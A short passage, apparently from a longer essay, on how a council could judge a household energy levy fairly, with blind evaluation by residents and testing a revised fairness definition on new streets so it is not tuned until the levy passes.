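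Afterwards, residents should judge the results without knowing which rule produced them. They could see how much each household saved, how often it lost the cheap hours, and what data the system collected about it. Some should be residents whose answers the council did not use when it designed the rule, because a rule can suit the people consulted and still fail everyone else.

If most judges reject a result that met the council's definition of fairness, the definition probably leaves out something they care about. The council could then revise the definition, but it would have to test the new one on different streets. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting the definition until the levy passed.
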